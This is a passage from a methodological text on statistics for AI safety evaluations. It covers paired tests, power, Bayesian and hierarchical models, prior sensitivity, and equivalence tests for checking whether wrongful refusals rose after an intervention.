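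Software-repair tasks from the same repository were much less correlated, typically at about 0.04. Choosing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Safety prompts written from a template are probably closer to the mathematics problems, but Qiu did not test any.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu constructed 95% intervals by resampling whole templates, and these contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. For the software tasks, intervals based on two repositories contained the true score 53% of the time. Intervals based on one repository never did, because a single repository gives no information about how much repositories differ.

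Qiu estimates ρ from earlier evaluations and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This brought the success rate back to between 93% and 98% for the score on a single attempt. A developer could do the same with data from earlier interventions, if those interventions affected related prompts in a similar way. An easier precaution is to write 200 prompts from 100 ideas rather than from 10.

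### Where normal approximations fail

The paired standard error depends on a normal approximation, which becomes unreliable when few prompts flip. If only 5 of the 200 prompts had flipped, all from unsafe to safe, the normal calculation would give a 95% interval from −4.7 to −0.3 points and p = 0.024. The exact McNemar p-value would be 0.0625, because if flips in either direction are equally likely, five flips all go the same way one time in 16. The exact test depends only on the prompts that flipped, so its p-value can't go below 0.05 with fewer than six flips, however many prompts are tested.

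When there are no flips, the normal approximation gives a standard error of zero and an interval of zero width, as if the developer were certain that nothing had changed.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the mathematical result behind the normal approximation.) They simulated 80,000 datasets with known true rates, each containing 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. For a single model with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and the percentage was lower for smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less often than they should, because resampling a handful of outcomes can't produce outcomes that the original sample lacks.

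For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which shifts the estimate slightly towards 50% and never has zero width. For the developer's 18 unsafe responses out of 200, the Wilson interval is 5.8% to 13.8%, compared with 5.0% to 13.0% from the normal approximation.

In the simulations of paired comparisons, only the Bayesian methods did well with small samples. However, the simulations compared these methods with the normal approximation and the bootstrap, not with the frequentist intervals designed for small paired samples.

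*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a free software package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data. The paper supports these choices with simulations on invented data and on samples from real benchmark results. For paired yes-or-no data with 15 to 100 items, it recommends the Bonett–Price interval and the mid-p variant of the McNemar test. With fewer than 15 items, the package reports no statistics.

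The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary flip in each direction and two imaginary prompts before applying the usual formula. In the developer's original example, the flips become 21 and 9 out of 202 prompts, and the interval is −11.2 to −0.7 percentage points, almost the same as before. With only five flips, all towards safety, the interval is −5.0 to +0.1 percentage points, which includes zero, so the improvement no longer looks certain.

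In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval contained the true value at least 90% of the time in every setting, and on average more often than the intended 95%. Its worst-case rate was higher than that of the Bayesian paired method of Bowyer and colleagues, and it was much faster to compute.

Bootstrap intervals did badly on the simulated data, containing the true difference 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. On samples from real benchmarks, they contained it 83% and 95.5% of the time. The simulated data deliberately include lopsided cases, such as one model winning almost every disagreement. An effective safety intervention should also change responses mostly in one direction, so the advice against the bootstrap for samples under 100 still seems sound for safety work.

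The mid-p variant makes the exact McNemar test less conservative. With few flips, the possible p-values are far apart, so an exact test designed to allow at most 5% false alarms often produces far fewer. On real benchmark data, Arawjo measured a false alarm rate of 1.7% for the exact test. Mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split, which raised the false alarm rate to 3.2% and the share of real differences detected from 29.0% to 33.5%.

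For the developer's 20 and 8 flips, mid-p gives 0.024, compared with 0.036 from the exact test. Unlike the exact test, mid-p doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5%. For example, it gives 0.031 for five flips in the same direction, although an unchanged model that flips five times would produce such a split 6.25% of the time. The Bonett–Price interval for the same five flips just includes zero, so even Arawjo's two recommended methods can disagree near the threshold.

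The four tests on the developer's data gave p-values of 0.064, 0.022, 0.036 and 0.024. The first test wastes information, but the other three are all defensible, so the developer should choose a test before running the evaluation. For 200 prompts with a reasonable number of flips, the exact McNemar test with a paired confidence interval is a safe choice.

### How large a change the test can detect

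*Power* is the probability that a test will give a significant result when there is a real change of a given size. A developer can work it out before collecting the final data, using a standard error estimated from a pilot or an earlier evaluation.

To be significant at the 5% level, an estimated change has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The *minimum detectable change* is therefore

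(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

With a standard error of 2.6 points, this comes to 7.3 points. If the intervention truly lowered the unsafe rate by 6 points, from 15% to 9%, the paired calculation would give a significant result only about 63% of the time, and the exact McNemar test would do so somewhat less often.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis isn't evidence that the intervention did nothing. Showing that requires an equivalence test. These calculations assume that the developer fixed the number of prompts in advance and didn't stop early because the results looked good.

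Turning the formula around gives the number of prompts needed to detect a true change of size δ with 80% power:

n = 7.85 × (variance of the measured change on one prompt) / δ².

The factor 7.85 comes from squaring 2.8 before rounding it. With the developer's variance of 0.1364, detecting a 6-point fall takes about 300 paired prompts. Comparing totals from separate lists of prompts would take about 460 prompts in each run. Detecting a 3-point fall would take about 1,200 paired prompts if flips stayed equally common.

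Sampling more responses per prompt can also make smaller changes detectable. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points. For the system prompt that fixed half of the borderline prompts, the same increase lowers it from 6.2 to 3.4 points. That system prompt's true effect was 5 points, so the extra responses would allow the test to detect it reliably.

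The developer should set δ to the smallest change worth detecting, chosen on practical grounds. Setting δ to the observed change after the test adds no information, because the resulting "power" is only the p-value in another form.

### Why significant results exaggerate

With a standard error of 2.6 points, an estimated change must be at least 5.1 points to be significant. If the true fall is 3 points, any significant estimate of it will be at least 70% too large because of chance.

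The table shows how strong this effect is for the developer's design, assuming that the standard error stays at 2.6 points.

| True fall | Chance of a significant result | Average size of the significant estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 6.2 points |
| 3 points | 21% | 6.6 points |
| 6 points | 63% | 7.6 points |
| 10 points | 97% | 10.2 points |

When the true fall in the unsafe rate is 1 point, significant results overstate it sixfold on average, and about one in seven of them wrongly shows a rise. When the true fall is 10 points, almost every estimate is significant, so considering only the significant ones distorts the estimated fall very little.

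The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all 200-prompt evaluations of the same intervention, significant or not, equals the true change. The exaggeration comes from reporting only the significant estimates, or from testing ten interventions and launching the one with the best result. Statisticians call this exaggeration the *winner's curse*.

If a developer ran only one evaluation and would have published any result, the 6-point estimate needs no correction for selective publication, though its interval is wide. A reader who suspects that other evaluations went unpublished should expect the real improvement to be smaller. The developer can address this concern by collecting new responses from both versions of the model and publishing the new estimate even if it is no longer significant.

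## Bayesian estimates of the change

A developer usually wants to know the probability that the unsafe rate fell, which a p-value doesn't measure. The developer can calculate it from a posterior distribution, but only after choosing a prior.

### The Beta-binomial model

The usual prior for a single unsafe rate is a *Beta distribution*, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two settings, a and b. Beta(1, 1) is uniform. Raising a shifts the distribution towards high rates, and raising b shifts it towards low ones. If r of n responses are unsafe, the prior Beta(a, b) becomes the posterior

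Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

The Beta density at a rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and the probability of r unsafe responses out of n is proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^(n−r). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a Beta distribution, with parameters a + r and b + n − r. Its mean is (a + r)/(a + b + n), so the prior affects it as much as a + b earlier responses would, a of them unsafe.

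With uniform priors, the developer's 30 unsafe responses out of 200 give Beta(31, 171) for the rate before the intervention, and the 18 afterwards give Beta(19, 183). The means are 15.3% and 9.4%. The developer draws one value from each posterior, checks which is lower, and repeats this thousands of times. The rate after the intervention is lower in about 97% of the draws, so the probability that the rate fell is about 0.97. The 95% *credible interval* for the change, the range that holds 95% of its posterior, runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 0.4 points.

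This calculation ignores the pairing by treating the two runs as independent samples. A paired version uses only the 28 flips. Let θ be the probability that a flip goes from unsafe to safe. The average rate fell if θ is above one half. With a uniform prior, 20 flips from unsafe to safe and 8 in the other direction give a Beta(21, 9) posterior, so the probability that θ is above one half is 98.8%.

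Estimating the size of the change requires a prior for all four cells of the before-and-after table. The *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes, can serve as this prior. If the prior adds one imaginary prompt to each cell, the 95% interval for the change is −11.1 to −0.7 points. The Bonett–Price interval was nearly the same, at −11.2 to −0.7, because that method also adds one imaginary flip in each direction.

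*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Beta and Dirichlet posteriors for scoring language models, recommends the cruder rule of declaring a difference only when two credible intervals don't overlap. The separate intervals here, 10.7% to 20.6% and 5.8% to 13.8%, overlap, so the change would not count as a difference under this rule, even though the paired posterior gives a probability of 0.99 that the rate fell. The posterior of the change itself is a better basis for the judgement.

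### What the Bayes factor adds

The 0.99 comes from a continuous prior, which assigns probability zero to any single value of θ, including one half, the value for no change. A *Bayes factor* can compare the hypothesis of exactly no change with the hypothesis of some change. It measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other.

If the intervention changed nothing, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and a split of exactly 20 to 8 has a probability of 1.16%. Under the alternative, with a uniform prior for θ from 0 to 1, all 29 possible splits of 28 flips are equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/29, or 3.45%. The Bayes factor is 3.45/1.16, or about 3 in favour of a change.

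That is weak evidence, although the exact McNemar p-value of 0.036 looks fairly strong. One reason for the gap is that the p-value is calculated without an alternative hypothesis. A split of 20 to 8 is unusual under a fair coin, but it is also not very probable under a hypothesis that spreads probability over every possible imbalance. Much of the uniform prior is on values of θ, such as 0.1 or 0.95, that make this split less likely than a fair coin does.

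The answer therefore depends on the prior for θ under the alternative:

| Prior for θ if something changed | Bayes factor for a change |
|---|---|
| Probably between 40% and 60%: Beta(50, 50) | 1.6 |
| Probably between 21% and 79%: Beta(5, 5) | 3.7 |
| Anything from 0 to 100%, equally likely | 3.0 |
| Anything from 50% to 100%, equally likely | 5.9 |
| Exactly 20/28, chosen after seeing the data | 14.2 |

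The prior in the fourth row suits a developer who is sure that the intervention can't do harm. The prior in the last row is fitted to the data, which isn't legitimate, but it shows that the largest Bayes factor any prior for θ can produce from these flips is 14.2.

Bayes factors and p-values can support opposite conclusions. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) compared two question-answering systems that got 72.4% and 68.9% of 2,376 questions right. The p-value was 0.0037, and the posterior probability that the first system was better was 0.996. Yet the Bayes factor was about 1.4 in favour of a difference smaller than one percentage point. The uniform priors on the two accuracies allowed for very large differences, so they gave a difference under one point a prior probability of about 2%, which the data raised to about 3%.

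Sadeqi Azer and colleagues warn that Bayes factors are highly sensitive to the prior, much more so than posterior intervals. With enough data, the posterior settles near the observed value under any reasonable prior. Even then, the Bayes factor averages over the whole prior, so including effects nobody expects lowers the support for the alternative.

Multiplying the Bayes factor by the prior odds gives the posterior odds, which can be converted to a probability. With a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of a change, a developer who thought a change and no change equally likely would go from odds of 1:1 to 3:1, a 75% probability that the behaviour changed. If only one in ten such interventions changes behaviour, the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, a 25% probability.

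The weight given to "exactly no change" should depend on the intervention. A filter that never triggers on these prompts leaves every rate exactly as it was. Further training changes the model's weights and will almost certainly shift the rates at least slightly, so for a retrained model it is usually more useful to estimate the size of the change than the probability that there was none.

### One posterior per prompt

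All these calculations describe the set of prompts as a whole. Kher and colleagues instead give each prompt its own Beta prior and update it with the repeated responses to that prompt. They can then use the separate posteriors to answer several questions about the set.

They draw one value for each prompt from its posterior, take the average, and repeat 10,000 times to get a posterior for the mean rate. Taking the lowest value in each draw instead of the average gives a posterior for the worst prompt. They estimate the number of prompts above a threshold by adding up each prompt's probability of being above it, and an exact formula gives the full distribution of the count. A developer can do the same for the old and new versions of the model and subtract draw by draw to get a posterior for the change.

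An average over prompts can hide differences on individual prompts. When Kher and colleagues had a judge compare two OpenAI models on 80 prompts, the judge preferred each model about half the time on average. But the judge preferred one model more than 75% of the time on 23 prompts, and reliably preferred the other on about 20. Two versions of a model could likewise have the same average unsafe rate while failing on different prompts.

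Because some prompts are more uncertain than others, Kher and colleagues also tested *adaptive sampling*, which after each response picks the prompt whose next response should most reduce the uncertainty about the number of prompts above the threshold. On two agent benchmarks, this needed 43–44% fewer responses than cycling through the prompts in order.

Adaptive sampling saved no responses on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts that GPT-4o mini almost always refused, where the threshold was a refusal rate of 95%. It takes dozens of refusals in a row to be fairly sure that a prompt's rate is above 95% rather than, say, 93%. Almost every prompt needed that many, so there were few easy prompts to skip. With thresholds of 80% or lower, a few refusals were enough to place most prompts above the threshold, and adaptive sampling saved 54–84% of the responses.

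A developer who samples adaptively before and after an intervention should collect the same number of responses to each prompt from both versions. Otherwise, part of the measured change may come from differences in how often each prompt was sampled. Kher and colleagues simulated a comparison of two systems on 50 prompts, with a budget of 25 responses per system. Using a rule that chose prompts jointly for both systems identified the better system in 84% of runs, compared with 73.5% for cycling through the prompts.

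Separate priors work badly when there are few responses per prompt, and the developer's data has only one per prompt in each run. Under a uniform prior, a prompt's posterior mean is 2/3 after one unsafe response and 1/3 after one safe one. Averaged over 200 prompts, the estimated unsafe rate is 38% before the intervention and 36% after it, although the observed rates were 15% and 9%. The estimates are so far off because each prompt's prior counts as much as two responses, and the prompt has only one. Even with ten responses per prompt, an observed rate of 15% would give an estimate of 21%.

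The threshold count also depends on the choice of prior. On JailbreakBench with five responses per prompt, Kher and colleagues found that switching between five symmetric priors, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1), changed the average error in the count by 60 prompts or more out of 100. After five refusals out of five, Beta(1, 1) gives a 26% probability that the refusal rate is above 95%. Beta(0.1, 0.1), which assumes that rates are usually close to 0 or 1, gives 89%.

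### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* avoids this problem by estimating from the data how much prompts typically differ. It still gives each prompt its own rate, but treats these rates as draws from a shared distribution, which it estimates at the same time. If most prompts in the set get safe responses, the estimate for a prompt with only one response is pulled towards a high rate of safe responses.

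Such models usually work with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because log-odds can take any value while rates must stay between 0 and 1. For prompt i in group g, a model of an intervention could be

log-odds of an unsafe response = αᵢ + (β + u_g + vᵢ) × t,

where t is 0 before the intervention and 1 after it. The starting level αᵢ differs from prompt to prompt. The average effect of the intervention is β, while u_g is the amount by which the effect in group g departs from that average, and vᵢ does the same for a single prompt. The model assumes that the α, u and v values each follow a normal distribution, and it estimates the spread of each. As with V and W earlier, estimating the spread of the vᵢ takes repeated responses to each prompt.

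A constant effect on the log-odds changes the rate by a number of percentage points that depends on the starting rate. A fall from 15% to 9% is a change of −0.58 in the log-odds, and the same change would lower a rate of 1% to 0.56%. Before reporting a result, the developer should convert the estimates back into rates for each prompt and average those rates.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting models of this kind. The posterior has no simple formula, so the software draws thousands of plausible sets of values from it by simulation, in four separate runs that should agree. One example has the same structure as a safety intervention. They tested four models on up to 165 agent tasks at three levels of difficulty, changed how much reasoning two of the models could do, and let the effect of reasoning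 vary with the model and the difficulty. Most tasks had either all successful attempts or all failed ones, so they drew each task's success rate from a Beta distribution, which can fit that pattern. Harmful prompts that a model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers would call for a similar choice.

Hierarchical models are most useful when some groups of prompts are small. Estimating every group separately gives very noisy results for the small ones, and merging all groups hides real differences. *Partial pooling* is a compromise. If a group's own estimate has standard error s, and true effects differ between groups with standard deviation τ, then approximately

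pooled estimate = w × group's own estimate + (1 − w) × average effect, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Suppose an intervention lowers the unsafe rate by 6 points on average, and τ is 4 points. In two groups, the observed rate instead rises by 10 points. The first group has 10 prompts and a standard error of 11.7 points, so w is about 0.1 and the pooled estimate is a fall of 4.3 points. The second has 100 prompts and a standard error of 3.7 points, so w is 0.54 and the pooled estimate is a rise of 2.6 points. The observed rise gets less weight in the smaller group because its standard error is larger.

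Pooling is sensible on average, but it can hide a group that the intervention harmed. If τ were only 1 point, the pooled estimate for the large group would be a fall of 4.9 points, despite an observed rise of 10. The prior for τ therefore matters, especially when there are too few groups to estimate τ well. In two of their examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that gives a 95% probability that the spread between domains is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. For a typical unsafe rate of 15%, a shift of 0.2 either way gives a rate of about 13% or 18%. In one of these examples, a model scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a gap of 1.8 on the log-odds scale, but the data from thousands of questions outweighed the prior. A developer who used the same prior for the spread of intervention effects across a few small groups would almost be assuming that the intervention works equally well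 in every group.

The developer can check whether pooling suits the data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks with either a language model or only the internet. Its analysis fitted some statistical models with a separate effect for each task and others with partially pooled effects, then chose a pooled one by testing how well each predicted results left out of the fit. A simpler method starts from paired differences, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) does to compare full evaluations with shortened ones. It estimates the average item-by-item difference within each evaluation, then pools those averages in a hierarchical model.

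Priors also help when an intervention removes every unsafe response in a group. An ordinary logistic regression then estimates an infinite effect, because log-odds fall without limit as a rate approaches zero. A prior keeps the estimate finite but partly determines its value. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) had the same problem with models that always chose one option. In those cases, it bases its conclusions on the end of the credible interval that the data determine, not on the central estimate.

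With plenty of data, a hierarchical model may lead to much the same conclusions as a simpler method. Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks with 257 to 3,498 questions each, and found the same differences with a hierarchical model as with ordinary t-tests. NIST likewise found that well-specified models of this type give similar estimates of accuracy to simpler methods and estimate the uncertainty more efficiently. These models also rest on more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check.

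### How much the prior matters

The most common objection to Bayesian methods is that the analyst could pick a prior that produces the desired answer. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a stated prior is open to criticism, and that a uniform prior is often unreasonable because people know something about how a model will perform. They recommend a *prior predictive check*, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior alone to see whether they look plausible. For instance, several of their examples use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the overall log-odds. This prior would be a poor starting point for many safety evaluations, because it puts 95% of the probability on rates between 12% and 88% and almost none on rates around 1%.

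The most direct answer to the objection is to repeat the analysis with different priors. The developer's paired estimate was a fall of 6 points with a standard error of 2.6. A sceptic might expect most interventions to do little, and use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. Alternatively, suppose that earlier evaluations of similar interventions found falls averaging 2 points, and that true effects varied around this with a standard deviation of 2 points. Combining each prior with the data, weighted by precision as in partial pooling, gives:

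| Prior for the change | Estimate (points) | 95% credible interval | Probability that the rate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −6.0 | −11.1 to −0.9 | 0.99 |
| Sceptical: 0 ± 3 | −3.4 | −7.3 to +0.4 | 0.96 |
| Earlier evaluations: −2 ± 2 | −3.5 | −6.6 to −0.4 | 0.99 |
| Earlier evaluations, discounted: −2 ± 4 | −4.8 | −9.1 to −0.5 | 0.99 |

The conclusion that the rate fell depends little on the choice of prior. Among priors centred on zero, only those with a standard deviation below about 2.7 points reduce the probability of a fall to under 0.95. The size of the fall is much less certain, since both the sceptic and the developer who relies on past results would estimate it at a little over half of the observed improvement.

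In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) build this kind of check into the analysis by starting with a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of posteriors that results. For the four priors in the table, the developer would report a fall of 3.4 to 6.0 points and a probability of 0.96 to 0.99.

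Earlier results deserve full weight only if they came from comparable conditions. The average effect of earlier system prompts is weak evidence about the effect of further training, and results from an older model or a different set of attacks may not carry over. The average will also be too optimistic if the developer kept records only of the interventions that worked. One way to discount earlier evaluations is to widen the prior. In the last row of the table, doubling the prior's standard deviation reduces their weight to a quarter. For a Beta prior built from 400 old responses, multiplying both counts by 0.1 gives those responses the weight of 40.

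Adding old responses to only one side of the comparison is particularly risky. Suppose the developer adds an earlier run of the unmodified model to the "before" data, and a stricter judge labelled 44 of that run's 200 responses unsafe. In the unpaired analysis, the probability that the unsafe rate fell would go from 0.97 to above 0.999, partly because that judge was stricter.

Earlier results can also show which individual questions are difficult. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, used the scores of six OpenAI models on the same questions to estimate where a new model ranked among them. With 20 questions, the most likely position had a probability of at least 65%. This approach assumes that the same questions are hard for the new model, which is risky when a safety intervention is designed to change how the model responds to particular prompts.

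### Reasons to stay frequentist

Arawjo considered making the evalstats package Bayesian but decided against it. Users can find it hard to construct good priors, many Bayesian methods need heavy computation, and several of the package's intended audiences may expect frequentist output. Some of the Bayesian intervals Arawjo tested were also wider than necessary. The Bayesian paired method that did well in Bowyer and colleagues' small-sample tests became less reliable beyond about 125 items, which would rule it out for the developer's 200 prompts.

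Arawjo nevertheless calls a Bayesian version an exciting direction for future work, since it could use prior information and would produce the kind of probability statement that many people wrongly read into a confidence interval. The objection about computation doesn't apply to the developer's simplest analysis, because one line of code computes the posterior for the 28 flips. For a single set of prompts like this one, the flat-prior posterior and the paired confidence interval lead to nearly the same conclusion. A hierarchical model is worth the extra work when the prompts fall into several groups, some of them small, and the developer needs an estimate for each.

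## What can show that behaviour did not change

A safety intervention can also make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A developer who has lowered the unsafe rate will often want to show that the rate of wrongful refusals stayed the same. The tests in the previous sections can't show this, because they are designed to detect a change.

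Suppose two developers each put a list of harmless prompts to their model once before an intervention and once after it.

| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 | 1,000 |
| Newly refused | 8 | 16 |
| No longer refused | 6 | 12 |
| Change in the refusal rate | +1.0 points | +0.4 points |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 90% confidence interval | −2.1 to +4.1 points | −0.5 to +1.3 points |

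Neither change is significant, but only the second developer has good evidence that little changed. The large test makes any rise in wrongful refusals above about 1.3 points implausible, while the small test is compatible with a rise of 4 points, despite having the higher p-value.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

A test that is too small can miss a real change. The change in the small test has a standard error of 1.9 points. If the intervention had raised the refusal rate by 3 points, this test would find a significant change only about a third of the time. The rest of the time, the developer would see a non-significant result and might announce that the intervention had no side effects.

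Treating non-significance as proof of no change also rewards bad evaluations. A developer who tests only five prompts cannot get the six flips that the exact McNemar test requires for significance, whatever the intervention does.

An *equivalence test* reverses the usual burden of proof by presuming that behaviour changed. The developer first chooses a *margin*, the largest change that would still be negligible in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true change is at least as large as the margin, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject it. A small or noisy evaluation therefore correctly fails to show equivalence.

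### Two one-sided tests

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of 2 points, one null hypothesis is that the refusal rate rose by 2 points or more, and the other is that it fell by 2 points or more. The developer can claim equivalence only after rejecting both.

In the small test, the estimate of +1.0 is 0.53 standard errors below +2, which gives p = 0.30 for the first hypothesis, and 1.6 standard errors above −2, which gives p = 0.054 for the second. In the large test, the p-values are 0.001 and 0.000003. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which applies the procedure to ten language models, reports the larger of the two p-values because both hypotheses must be rejected. By that rule, the result is p = 0.30 for the small test and p = 0.001 for the large one.

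If each one-sided test uses a 5% threshold, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin, so checking the interval is a quicker way to get the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because that leaves 5% on each side, matching the threshold of each test. Running two tests doesn't double the risk of a false claim, because the true change can't be above +2 and below −2 at the same time. If the true change is exactly +2, the developer will wrongly claim equivalence at most about 5% of the time.

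At that rate of flips, the small test's 200 prompts were too few to show that any change was within the 2-point margin, even with equal numbers of flips each way. With seven flips in each direction, the interval would still extend 3.1 points on either side of zero.

As in tests for a change, treating paraphrases as independent prompts makes the interval too narrow, but here that makes a false claim of *no* change more likely. If the large test had used 200 ideas worded five ways each, with the correlation of 0.25 from the earlier example, its interval would be wider, from −0.8 to +1.6 points, but still inside the margin.

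*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a related limitation of its equivalence tests. Each set-up produced one response per item at temperature 0, so the intervals account for variation from the choice of items but not for variation between repeated responses.

An evaluation can also find no change because it can't detect one. A judge that labels every answer "not refused" would produce no flips, however much the model had changed. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) shows how to guard against this. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight language models and asked each model whether anything had changed. The answers separated altered runs from untouched ones no better than guessing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the advantage over guessing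 below 0.0015.

Ferrara then put a model trained to detect such changes through the same procedure, and it classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 untouched runs correctly. The procedure could therefore have detected the ability in the other models if they had it. A developer could similarly include a version of the model that is known to refuse too much and check that the evaluation detects the excess refusals.

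A finding of "no change" can apply only to the behaviour that was measured. In the same study, one model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence in that answer was noticeably lower in altered runs, with a score of 0.647. Similarly, a model's refusal rate could stay constant while its answers to harmless questions become vaguer.

### Showing that behaviour did not get worse

Developers rarely mind if wrongful refusals become less common, so they can use a *non-inferiority test*, which keeps only the one-sided test against a rise of 2 points or more. If the upper end of the 90% interval is below +2, the developer can claim that wrongful refusals did not become materially more common. The upper end is +4.1 in the small test, which fails, and +1.3 in the large test, which passes.

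When behaviour improves, a result can pass the test for not getting worse but fail the test for equivalence. If 8 of 1,000 prompts were newly refused and 30 were no longer refused, the interval for the change in refusal rate would run from −3.2 to −1.2 points. This result would easily pass the first test, but it would fail the second with a 2-point margin because the interval extends below −2.

A one-sided test also suits a developer who wants to replace an expensive safety filter with a cheaper one. The margin has to be smaller than the original filter's benefit. If that filter lowers the unsafe rate by 6 points, a replacement that does nothing could pass a test with a 6-point margin. A 3-point margin would ensure that the replacement keeps at least half of the benefit, assuming the 6-point figure is accurate.

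Small losses can add up over several updates. If a test allows each update to raise the wrongful refusal rate by just under 2 percentage points over the previous version, five updates could all pass while the rate rises by nearly 10 points in total. Comparing every update with the same version avoids this.

### Justifying a margin

The margin depends on how much a change matters, so statistics can't determine it. For wrongful refusals, the developer could ask how large a rise would be a reason not to launch the intervention. In a service that receives 10 million harmless requests a day, a 2-percentage-point rise would mean 200,000 more refusals a day, if the test prompts are representative. That might be acceptable in exchange for a large reduction in dangerous answers but not for a small one.

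The margin also has to be appropriate for the starting rate. A rise in the unsafe rate from 1% to 2.5% would fall within a 2-point margin, even though the rate had more than doubled.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points to test whether eight models are equivalent on its measure of fidelity. The gap between these eight and another group of models was 30 to 48 points, so a 5-point difference would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. The study also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points, for readers who would prefer a stricter or looser standard.

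Other margins are based on the spread of the scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allows a difference of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the typical disagreement between annotators. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) allows 0.25 points on a five-point rating scale, and notes that a common rule of half a standard deviation would have allowed 0.44.

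Rules such as setting the margin at half a standard deviation stop researchers from picking a convenient number, but they are weaker than justifying the margin by the consequences of a change. A noisier rating scale has a larger standard deviation, so this rule would give it a wider margin, even though noise doesn't make a change less harmful.

An equivalence test whose margin comes from a rival theory tests that theory, not whether the change is negligible. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found that further training improved a model's accuracy on long puzzles by only 0.9 points. Their equivalence test used a margin of 5 points, the smallest gain they took a competing explanation to imply. Passing that test is evidence against the competing explanation but doesn't show that a gain of 3 or 4 points would be negligible. The test also used the averages of only three runs,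 which give a very rough estimate of how much runs vary.

### Margins chosen after seeing the data

The 5% limit on false claims of equivalence holds only if the margin doesn't depend on the result. Any confidence interval fits inside a wide enough margin, so a developer who chose the margin after seeing the interval could always claim equivalence. The developer with the small test could choose 5 points, and another whose interval reached +9 could choose 10.

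The choice of margin can matter a good deal. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by their average prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03. Someone who chose the margin after seeing the results could have reported that either half or all of the pairs were equivalent.

A developer who set no margin in advance can still report the interval, or the smallest margin the data would satisfy, as a description. *Generating Workflow DAGs* set a margin of 5 points beforehand and found one set-up equivalent to GPT-5.2. A comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed a margin of 7 points, so the study calls that result near-parity rather than a match. A third comparison, involving GPT-4.1, would have needed 12 points. The positive result is also more convincing because the same test rejected another set-up.

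In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of calculating changes to models' internal activations that would make unsafe tool calls more or less common. The effects of the two methods differed by at most 1.8 points, but the final test had only 40 scenarios from 19 related families. They concluded that their main comparisons established neither an advantage for one method nor equivalence between the two. They labelled an analysis with a 7-point margin as exploratory because they had introduced the margin after seeing the outcomes.

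### Significant changes within the margin

A change can be statistically significant and still be within the margin. Suppose a third developer tests 10,000 harmless prompts, and the model newly refuses 170 of them and no longer refuses 110. The refusal rate has risen by 0.6 points, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 0.9 and a p-value of about 0.0004. The developer should report both that the rate almost certainly went up and that the rise is almost certainly smaller than the 2-point margin.

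Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, gave language models logic puzzles in English and Korean. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages on a McNemar test, but the differences stayed within a 10-point margin that the researchers had set in advance. They based this margin on the width of their difficulty levels, which is reasonable for grading puzzles but would be very generous for a safety test.

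In *Direct Preference Density Alignment*, the 90% interval for the difference between two systems' ratings ran from +0.002 to +0.229, just inside the margin of 0.25, the largest difference treated as negligible. The interval excludes zero, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, because the 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to +0.25. The test supports equivalence by the usual standard, but the true difference could plausibly be close to the margin.

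### Posterior probabilities and Bayes factors

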